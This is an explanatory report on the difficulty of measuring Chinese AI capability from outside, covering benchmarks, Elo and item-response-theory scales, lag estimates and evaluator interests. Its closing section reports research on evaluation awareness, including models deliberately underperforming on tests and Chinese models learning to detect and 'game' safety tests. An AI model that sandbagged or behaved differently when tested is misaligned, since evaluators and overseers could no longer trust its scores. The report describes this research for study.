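# Assessing Chinese AI from Outside: Why It Is Hard and How Chinese-Language Research and Collaboration Help

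## What outside observers try to find out about Chinese AI

People outside China have to infer how strong the country is in artificial intelligence (AI) from test results, company filings, patents, speeches and procurement notices. Government agencies, research institutes, universities and AI companies attempt this, and governments act on their conclusions, which vary widely. Among the estimates available in autumn 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap between the best Chinese models and their American rivals at around 3 percent, a record low, while *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

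Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) was an early report to describe the story of Chinese AI as a combination of two subjects, China and AI, that are both "already difficult enough to comprehend on their own". Ding wrote it at Oxford eight months after the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan to lead the world in AI. Much of the report corrects misconceptions, such as the belief that Chinese planning for AI began with that document. Few people can both evaluate software and do the research the report required, which included Ding's own translations, a compilation of metrics, and conversations with people who had consulted with Chinese companies and institutions.

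### Five questions in one

"How advanced is China in AI?" sounds like a single question. It runs together at least five:

1. What can the best Chinese models do?
2. What resources (chips, money, electricity, trained people) do Chinese developers have?
3. How widely do people and organisations in China use AI?
4. What do China's leaders and companies intend to do with it?
5. Which AI systems do China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have in service?

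Kahl and Mitre make a similar separation in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, arguing that the United States is in at least five distinct races with China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations and to bring it into the economy. They distinguish the races by what a country might win, whereas the list above is organised by what an observer would have to find out.

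An answer to one question about Chinese AI can be a poor guide to another. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American and Chinese models stood 2.7 percent apart, while private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 to 1. From the investment figures alone, an observer would have expected a much wider gap in performance. Private investment is also only part of a country's resources, and the Chinese state funds AI companies too, which is another reason not to infer resources from test scores or test scores from resources.

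Capabilities can also be a poor guide to intentions. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work. In this account, they want to put AI to use, and they support everything from chips to applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that constraints on the industry, as well as official policy, have pushed Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. If this is right, a ranking of models by general ability is weak evidence of whether policymakers are achieving their goals. But this is a specialist's interpretation, and start-up founders may have different goals from policymakers.

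### Indicators and validity

Observers can seldom answer any of the five questions by direct inspection, so they rely on indicators. An indicator is something observable, such as a test score or a count of papers, that serves as evidence about something that can't be observed directly. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method for this kind of measurement from the social sciences. The researcher starts with a broad idea, defines it explicitly, chooses indicators that fit the definition, and only then builds the instrument that produces numbers. People who argue about whether China is "ahead" have often skipped the second step, so they disagree about the definition while believing they disagree about the facts.

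Outside observers try to find out, for example, how widely businesses use AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarised a Stanford workshop at which some researchers estimated adoption from job advertisements and others from how often executives mentioned AI on calls with investors. Finance had by far the most mentions. Both indicators are cheaper and quicker to collect than a survey, but a bank's executives may talk to investors about AI well before the bank's staff use it.

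Validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what people use it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal checks of validity to psychology, where testers cannot directly verify traits such as personality. An indicator is valid for a particular use, and Wallach and colleagues insist that researchers check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. For example, a set of mathematics problems may fairly measure a model's mathematical ability, but anyone who cites the same score as evidence about the PLA needs a separate argument that it is valid for that use.

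### Some terms for models

Much of the evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A frontier model is one of the most capable models publicly known at a given date. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. Kearns (2026) complains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers tend to report benchmark results as if they were the ability being tested, although a model whose training data included the questions can score well from memory.

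An open-weight model's developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that outsiders can run and test it themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, did this for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the Chinese model from a public sharing site and ran it on servers it controlled, but had to reach the American models through online services.

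Compute is the processing power developers use to train or run models, and it depends on the number and quality of their chips. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. Distillation complicates assessment because a distilled model's good score is poor evidence that its developer could have reached that score without the stronger model.

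### Who is building AI in China

In *China x AI Reference list*, Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) advise caution with any source that claims "China does X", because even the party-state is a collection of bodies and people with their own plans. Ding made the same point in 2018 about agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments, each pursuing its own interests under central guidance.

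The leadership of the Communist Party sets the direction, and the State Council turns it into national plans. Several ministries share the work. The National Development and Reform Commission steers investment and approves major projects, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology writes action plans for the industry, the Ministry of Science and Technology appears to supervise the national AI research programme, and the Cyberspace Administration has joined in issuing AI plans. A think tank under the industry ministry evaluates models, so the ministry both promotes the sector and helps to grade it. Local governments sometimes act before the central government does. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council published its 2017 plan.

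Universities supply researchers and sometimes founders. Large technology firms such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent develop AI alongside their older businesses, and a group of younger companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have become known abroad by publishing the weights of their models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. CAISI put its market value at $7 billion on listing and $65 billion by mid-July, about six hundred times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. A valuation that high gives Z.ai a strong reason to care about its reputation, including how people around the world rate its next model.

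### Who is watching

The observers have interests too. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls and promotes American industry. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST, the standards institute that houses it, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". These interests are a reason to read CAISI's methods closely, but hardly a reason to throw out its results. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the scores. It also reported, as a mere advocate would not have, that the Chinese model cost less to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

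Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models mainly for dangerous abilities and has run its own comparison of Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks. It also works with its American counterpart, CAISI, as in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). When the two institutes run a test together, their shared result counts as a single finding.

Outside government, the research group Epoch AI rates models from both countries on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Stanford University publishes a yearly AI Index, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the two countries and warns about the reliability of benchmarks. Anyone who publishes an index benefits when others cite it. Funding also matters. At the time of the Stanford workshop, the AI Index's sponsors included Google, OpenAI and McKinsey, which all sell AI products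 or advice. Universities and think tanks also run programmes on China, whose staff read the plans and speeches that model testers mostly do not read. These programmes have a smaller stake, since they benefit if their subject continues to seem important.

Companies that sell to the military have a more obvious interest in how Chinese AI is assessed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI invoked China while pressing for a larger Pentagon budget for AI, and both won lucrative defence contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The AI Index figures show far more private investment in the United States than in China. The two claims differ in date and probably in what they count, and someone who heard only one would get a very skewed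 picture.

### Why clear indicators are scarce

Outsiders cannot see unpublished work. CAISI compares the most capable publicly released models from each country, but laboratories in either country may be holding back better ones, so the gap between the best models they have could be wider or narrower than the gap between those they have released. Public spending can be just as hard to see. AI is one of 16 national "mega-projects" in science and technology. Wagner and colleagues cite an estimate of about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) for each project, but note that the government publishes no official figure.

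Motives to promote and to conceal also make assessment harder. Z.ai described the coding ability of GLM-5.2 as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the American company Anthropic. CAISI found that it performed well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished software test. Both may have been honest, since Z.ai was referring to standard coding benchmarks and CAISI agreed that the model was probably the strongest open-weight one for coding. Still, a developer chooses which results to advertise, and may prefer not to say where its chips came from or whose model it distilled. Armed forces also have reasons to hide some systems and show off others.

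Many of the records are in Chinese, and some are closed to foreigners. Machine translation helps with the language, but Wagner and colleagues warn that it cannot convey why an official document uses one term rather than another, a choice that may depend on the Party's ideological vocabulary. They add that the government's own English versions sometimes differ in meaning from the Chinese, and that the field is hard even for people who read Chinese and have lived in China.

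Findings also go out of date within months. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. By April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro had taken its place. GLM-5.2 followed in June and was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. In July UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks. Their test was preliminary, and its overall estimate for Kimi K3 rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A paper on DeepSeek V4 Pro finished in May and published in August would have covered neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3.

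### Decisions that rest on the answers

Governments have to make AI policy without waiting for better evidence. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American AI policy in July 2026 as at a crossroads because of Chinese advances. Export controls are the clearest example. The United States and its partners restrict China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, but Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, report that China has been catching up rapidly. Opponents of the controls can call that a failure, and supporters can reply that the gap would have closed sooner without them. Both can cite the same test scores, because the scores measure capabilities, while the dispute is about how restricting resources affects those capabilities.

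Deciding whether to slow AI development is harder still. Opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would use the time to pull ahead, and evaluating that argument requires judging China's intentions as well as its models. Defence planners also need to know which AI systems the PLA has in service, and they cannot learn this from public benchmarks.

Governments and companies must also decide whether to build on Chinese open-weight models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) presents China's open models as supporting its industrial dominance. If that is correct, data on who uses these models and for what matter more to the decision than small differences in test scores.

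## What it means to be "behind": percentages, ratings and months

In spring 2026, three serious institutions had different estimates of how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of that year's AI Index, put the gap at 2.7 percent. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

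Stanford's figure is a score gap, the difference between two models on a performance scale at one date. CAISI's and Epoch's figures are time lags, the months between one country's models reaching a level of performance and another's reaching it. CAISI's eight months describes one model in April 2026, while Epoch's seven is an average over almost three years, including a long stretch in which no Chinese developer could match GPT-4, so the similar figures do not confirm each other. Stanford used chatbot users' votes, whereas CAISI and Epoch used tests with right and wrong answers.

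### Thirty-nine points

The votes come from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and choose the answer they prefer. Arena converts the votes into a rating for each model, on a scale based on the Elo ratings used in chess. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 percent of 1,464.

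Elo ratings exist to predict who will win. If model A has the rating R_A and model B the rating R_B, the chance that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A 39-point rating difference means that, leaving ties aside, a user comparing the two models would vote for the American one about 56 times in 100.

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 39 divided by 2,464, or 1.6 percent. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4 percent. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is on a Celsius thermometer, where 20 degrees isn't twice as warm as 10. The percentage also depends on which rating you divide by. Stanford's chapter gives the same 49-point lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4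 percent in another.

The percentages also make large differences look small. In May 2023 GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 174 points, which Stanford reports as 15.2 percent. By the Elo formula, GPT-4 would have won about 73 percent of the votes between the two.

Stanford HAI presents the 2.7 percent under the heading that the gap "has effectively closed". That is fair compared with 2023. But in February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points, or 0.4 percent, behind the leading American model, so the gap on this measure grew over the following year. Stanford's wording was already so favourable to China that Chinese institutions had no need to embellish it. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) repeated the general message, and a centre at Fudan University wrote that the American model led by "just 2.7%", under a heading about a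 gap that had narrowed significantly.

The state newspaper China Daily cited Stanford's index in October 2026, but its headline figure of around 3 percent came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. Stanford's 2.7 percent in March and Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent in October are different measures, so their similarity doesn't show that the gap held steady. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported in July that the gap, as measured by Bloomberg Intelligence, had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year before falling to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In the spring, one could therefore truthfully quote either 2.7 percent or something near 10, depending on the source.

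The July article mentions LiveBench, a benchmark that grades answers as right or wrong, and Bloomberg Intelligence may have taken its percentages from there. A share of correct answers at least has a real zero, but near the top of the range a small percentage lead can hide a large difference in the number of mistakes. A model that gets 96 percent of questions right leads one that gets 93 percent by about 3 percent, but it makes little more than half as many mistakes.

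### Tasks in place of voters

CAISI's estimate rests on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The basic idea is that a correct answer to a hard question is better evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions, and it uses the simplest version of the theory:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

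Here p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular task, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ (sigma), converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. When capability equals difficulty, x is zero and the model has a 50% chance of solving the task.

Nobody can observe θ or δ, so CAISI recorded which tasks each model solved, for 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and searched for the values that best fitted the whole record. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high capability.

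The results are easiest to read as odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Under the formula, a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI scales the scores so that each additional 200 points triples the odds. It scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The difference is 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power 2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

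That number is approximate. In their joint test in July, UK AISI and CAISI defined 400 points as a tenfold increase in odds, so 200 points is a factor of 3.16. If CAISI used the same scale in May and rounded, the ratio is about 14. CAISI also gives each score a margin of 28 points, and the two margins together put the ratio between about 10 and 16.

The gap may also sound more dramatic than it is. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, odds 12.5 times higher mean that GPT-5.5 solves it 93 percent of the time. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task nine times in ten, GPT-5.5 almost never fails, and few users would notice the difference. The advantage is greatest on hard tasks. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 solves it more than half the time.

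Arena's and CAISI's formulas describe the same curve, and on both scales a 400-point gap means tenfold odds. But the points measure different events, so Arena's 39-point gap and CAISI's 460-point gap can't be converted into each other or compared to decide which is right. On Arena, two models compete for a person's approval, and when both answer an everyday question correctly, the vote may depend on tone or layout. Stanford HAI adds that a high standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site. In CAISI's tests, a model attempts tasks, many of them hard enough that one model fails where another succeeds. Claude Opus 4.6 appears on both scales. It led the best Chinese model by 39 points on Arena and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 199 points in CAISI's tests. The comparison is rough because the Chinese models differ, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between Stanford and CAISI comes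 from what they measured.

CAISI also had to decide how much each kind of task should count, and it gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the hacking benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32 percent. On each of three mathematics benchmarks, the two models scored within 3 percentage points of each other. An evaluator who cared mainly about mathematics would have reported a much smaller gap from the same results. DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks implied a lag of only about two months.

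### Turning points into months

An evaluator can convert a score into a time lag by finding when American models passed the Chinese model's level. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. It also drew trend lines through each country's best models and found the American line about eight months ahead.

Epoch works from its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the formula resembles CAISI's but has an extra term:

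expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. So a point on Epoch's index, unlike a point on CAISI's scale, doesn't correspond to a fixed change in odds. An 8-point lead multiplies the odds by more than five on ARC-AGI but by less than two on WeirdML. Epoch fixes the scale by arbitrarily setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

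Epoch calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese model available that day and measuring how long ago the leading American model was last at the same level or below. It counts scores within one point of each other as equal. The seven-month figure is the average over all these days.

Other rules are just as reasonable. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three: compare the Chinese model with the nearest American frontier model above it, with the nearest one below it, or with a smooth line through the American scores. The first tends to understate the lag and the second to overstate it. scaling01 prefers the line because it treats both sides alike, but concedes that it can hide sudden changes of pace. Epoch AI's published scores as of 1 September 2026 show how much the choice of rule matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24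 April 2026, scores 149.2, and its lag on that day under each rule is as follows.

| Rule | Point of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest frontier model below | o3-pro, June 2025 (147.5) | 10.5 months |
| Trend line of the frontier | mid-July 2025 | 9 months |
| Nearest frontier model above | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 8.5 months |
| Epoch's rule, with one point of tolerance | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 (150.3) | 6.5 months |

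All four results come from one model and one set of scores. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored a tenth of a point higher, GPT-5 Pro would have counted as its equal, and the last figure would have dropped to about five months. Epoch's 90 percent interval for the score is far wider than that. It runs from 147.5 to 151.2, which corresponds to a lag of seven and a half to almost 11 months on the trend line.

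The estimated gap also depends on which model is assessed. CAISI's estimate is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, was stronger on Epoch's scores, at 151.0. By Epoch's rule, China was then about five months behind, while CAISI reported a gap of eight months a week later.

The gap between Chinese and American models can grow in points while shrinking in months. In May 2024 DeepSeek-V2 became the first Chinese model to come close to GPT-4, which was then 14 months old, so the lag was 14 months. On Epoch's current scores, DeepSeek-V2 was 3 points below the American frontier. In late April 2026 the best Chinese model was almost 11 points below the frontier but only about five months behind. The lag in months shrank because American progress had sped up. Epoch estimates that the frontier rose by about 6 points a year before developers introduced reasoning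 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by about 14 points a year from September 2024 onwards. When the frontier rises faster, a given number of points represents less time. Whether China was catching up between 2024 and 2026 therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in points or months.

### A test of the conversion

Dividing a score gap by the trend of 14 points a year can overstate the lag. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from January to late May 2026. This is close to a comparison of China with the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. The open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points and four months, whereas the trend would convert 8 points into a lag of nearly seven months.

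Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch's scores are uncertain, so it recalculated the index many times, each time from a random resampling of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. A model that is probably weaker can meet this generous standard. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew from four months to six. The remaining month is small enough to be explained by the data, since the frontier advances in jumps that a straight line smooths over, and Epoch gives the 8 points a range of 7 to 11.

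An earlier finding fits the shortcut even less well. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average gap of about 7 points and three months, but at the recent rate of progress 7 points would take six months. The average went back to January 2023, and at the slower pace of that early period 7 points would have taken more than a year. The size of a point may also have changed. Epoch described the 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models only 3 points apart in the September 2026 scores. Anyone converting points into months should therefore take both from the same edition of the index and say which rule produced the lag.

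### Objections to the statistics

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that the usual tools for estimating ability scores were made for human exams. AI evaluations have far fewer test-takers and far more questions. Models' abilities may also cluster, whereas those of human examinees tend to spread out more evenly. To test how well four estimation methods recovered known abilities, the researchers simulated results under 18,000 sets of conditions based on the characteristics of six widely used benchmarks. Some of the classical methods became unworkable on large benchmarks, and faster ones could rank models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed.

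CAISI's 35 models are few by the standards of human testing, so the criticism is relevant to its results, although Jiang and colleagues simulated neither CAISI's procedure nor Epoch's. Both organisations have done something to limit the problem. CAISI chose a version of the theory with only one number to estimate for each task, because it was simple and predicted results well. Epoch rates whole benchmarks instead of thousands of separate questions, but this leaves it with only a limited number of scores for each model. An estimation error is unlikely to reverse a gap of 460 points, but it could easily shift a lag by a month or two, because a tenth of a point can change the lag considerably.

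Defenders of the approach have made a general case for it but have not answered this criticism. In February 2026, five months before the paper by Jiang and colleagues, NIST argued that an explicit statistical model accounts for uncertainty better than simple averages do and also shows which tasks are hard. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, from August, collects supporting studies. In one of them, Kipnis and colleagues cut the 28,632 questions in six benchmarks to less than 3 percent of that number. These are good reasons to use the method, but they do not show how far to trust it with a few dozen models. Going back to plain averages would hardly help, because an average also depends on an unstated choice of weights and cannot be used to compare models that took different tests.

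Another objection is that no single number can describe a model's ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits Epoch's index with four separate skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which would not happen if all tasks lay on one scale from easy to hard. If abilities are separate, a model can be further behind in one than in another. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at hacking and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to 10 months. For a government worried about cyberattacks, this narrower figure is more useful than any average over five fields.

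### The newest estimates

By late 2026 the published figures had spread further apart. In Epoch's scores of 1 September, Kimi K3, released in July, was still the best Chinese model. By Epoch's day-by-day rule, it was about four and a half months behind on its release day and six months behind by 1 September. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so any published figure depends partly on when the analyst measured it.

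Around the same time, the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Epoch's estimate in May was also four months. If Mozilla took its figure from Epoch, the two estimates are not independent.

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent figure dates from October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Epoch's data predate that release. In the same China Daily article, Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put the lag at two to three months, "roughly the equivalent of a single model generation". Zhang described no method and, as the head of a Chinese AI institute, is not a neutral judge. The nine-month figure Ahmed reported in November is a forecast of how far the lag might grow. These estimates don't refute one another, because they concern different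 models, dates and skills. By all the careful estimates, the best Chinese models of mid-2026 were some months behind the best American ones on tests with right and wrong answers, though the number of months depends heavily on the rule used to calculate it.

### Two equally able laboratories

Imagine an American and a Chinese laboratory that always finish equally capable models on the same day. The American laboratory releases its models at once, while the Chinese one first spends six months on safety tests and official approvals. An outside evaluator, who can only test public models, would always find the Chinese laboratory six months behind. With scores rising 14 points a year, the evaluator would also find a gap of about 7 points, and better benchmarks or statistics would only confirm it.

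What outsiders measure is therefore a sum:

measured lag = lag in ability + Chinese release delay − American release delay

Suppose the measured lag is five months, and that Chinese developers hold their models back for one month and American developers for four. The lag in ability is then eight months. If the delays are swapped, it is two months. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low because leading closed laboratories hold some models back for safety, business or competitive reasons. The measured lag would also shrink if American companies began holding back their best models for longer, even if no Chinese laboratory had improved.

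## What test scores reveal about Chinese models

Release delays are one of several factors that can change the score outsiders see without any change in a model's ability. Others are the choice of benchmarks, the instructions and budget the tester sets, and which models testers can get for comparison. The questions may also have been in the model's training data, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Some of these factors affect Chinese and American models differently.

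### Choosing the benchmarks

Suppose two equally good models take 40 tests and each wins 20. One developer can publish 25 results, including all of its model's 20 wins, and report a victory of 20 to 5. Every published number would be true. The developer may have a good reason, such as reporting the tests closest to its customers' work, but readers can't tell how the other 15 tests went.

In CAISI's comparison, how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier depended on the benchmarks used. It was about two months behind on those in DeepSeek's own technical report, where it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and about eight months behind on CAISI's suite.

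CAISI's suite contains two held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are unpublished, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. One is PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. The other is a version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation calls this version "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen the tasks. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

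| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | held-out | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | semi-private | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |

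DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on PUMaC 2024, a set of 55 advanced high-school mathematics problems, missing about two each. The test was so easy for both models that it could hardly have shown any difference between them.

### Questions the model has seen before

Published benchmark questions, sometimes with the answers, can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A developer can also train its model on questions that only resemble the benchmark's. The model then has a real skill, but a narrower one than the score suggests.

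In the table, DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, and by 34 on PortBench, a held-out test of the same skill. Contamination could explain the wider gap if leaked questions raised DeepSeek's public score, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model from OpenAI, has almost the same pair of scores. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates the strongest models from the rest.

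The hacking scores support the same conclusion, since DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond even though that test is public. CAISI found a similar gap in late 2025 with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8. On Cybench, a hacking test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0 and GPT-5 scored 73.5. Tasks that require a model to plan and act over many steps seem to separate the two countries' models more than exam questions do, whether or not the tests have leaked.

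None of this rules out contamination in DeepSeek's case. To isolate the effect of contamination, a tester would need published and secret versions of the same test that are equally difficult, but PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified are different tests.

### What an advance commitment rules out

CAISI committed to its suite in advance, so it couldn't have dropped the tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro won, but the suite could still be unbalanced. By April 2026 CAISI knew from Kimi K2 Thinking which kinds of test tended to leave Chinese models far behind. A tester with that knowledge could design a suite likely to produce a large gap before seeing any new results. CAISI's suite doesn't look rigged in this way, since three of its nine benchmarks are mathematics tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did well. But its designers still had to decide what counts as general ability, and they could have decided wrongly.

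The commitment didn't cover how CAISI presented the results either. In a chart comparing DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks with its own, CAISI captioned its half as benchmarks "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models", so the full table is a better guide than the chart.

The suite can also change between evaluations. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so the lag seemed to have fallen from eight months to six. Part of that improvement may come from the change of suite, because the July version had no test of abstract reasoning, a field in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly. On PortBench, which CAISI used both times, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro.

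### Prompts, budgets and safeguards

Two testers can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because they used different prompts. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which told GLM-5.2 to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without the prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. That is more than the difference between any two models in CAISI's July mathematics results, so a tester who left out the prompt would have found GLM-5.2 clearly behind the other models in mathematics instead of level with them.

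Testers also limit how many tokens, or fragments of words, a model may read and write. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and CAISI says its token limit is one likely reason. A tight limit lowers scores most for models that need many tokens to reach an answer, and scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 needs more than its American rivals. But token limits don't always affect how models compare. When UK AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per task and added more tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before.

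A tester can check its set-up for mistakes by trying to reproduce the developer's own scores. CAISI reproduced the developer's scores for GLM-5.2 on two public benchmarks, so it is unlikely that CAISI installed the model badly or that the compressed version it ran was much weaker than the original.

CAISI also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for its capability tests, because a refusal would otherwise count as a failure. This makes sense for measuring ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets what CAISI tested. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much help a criminal could get from each model.

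### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 413 records of conversations and coding sessions from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. The main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The 12 models scored between 76 and 89 percent, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

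A model that recognises a test may score higher or lower than it otherwise would. It may deliberately underperform on a capability test, which O'Brien calls sandbagging in *Evaluation Awareness*, or it may use the knowledge that it is being tested to find a shortcut to the right answer. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise tests, and a model that can may still behave as it would anywhere else.

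Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that Chinese models' ability to detect safety tests rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives scores of 60 percent for Kimi K2.6 and 39 percent for GLM-5.1, compared with nearly 80 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Neo Research used fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation, so its percentages may not apply to tests of mathematics or coding.

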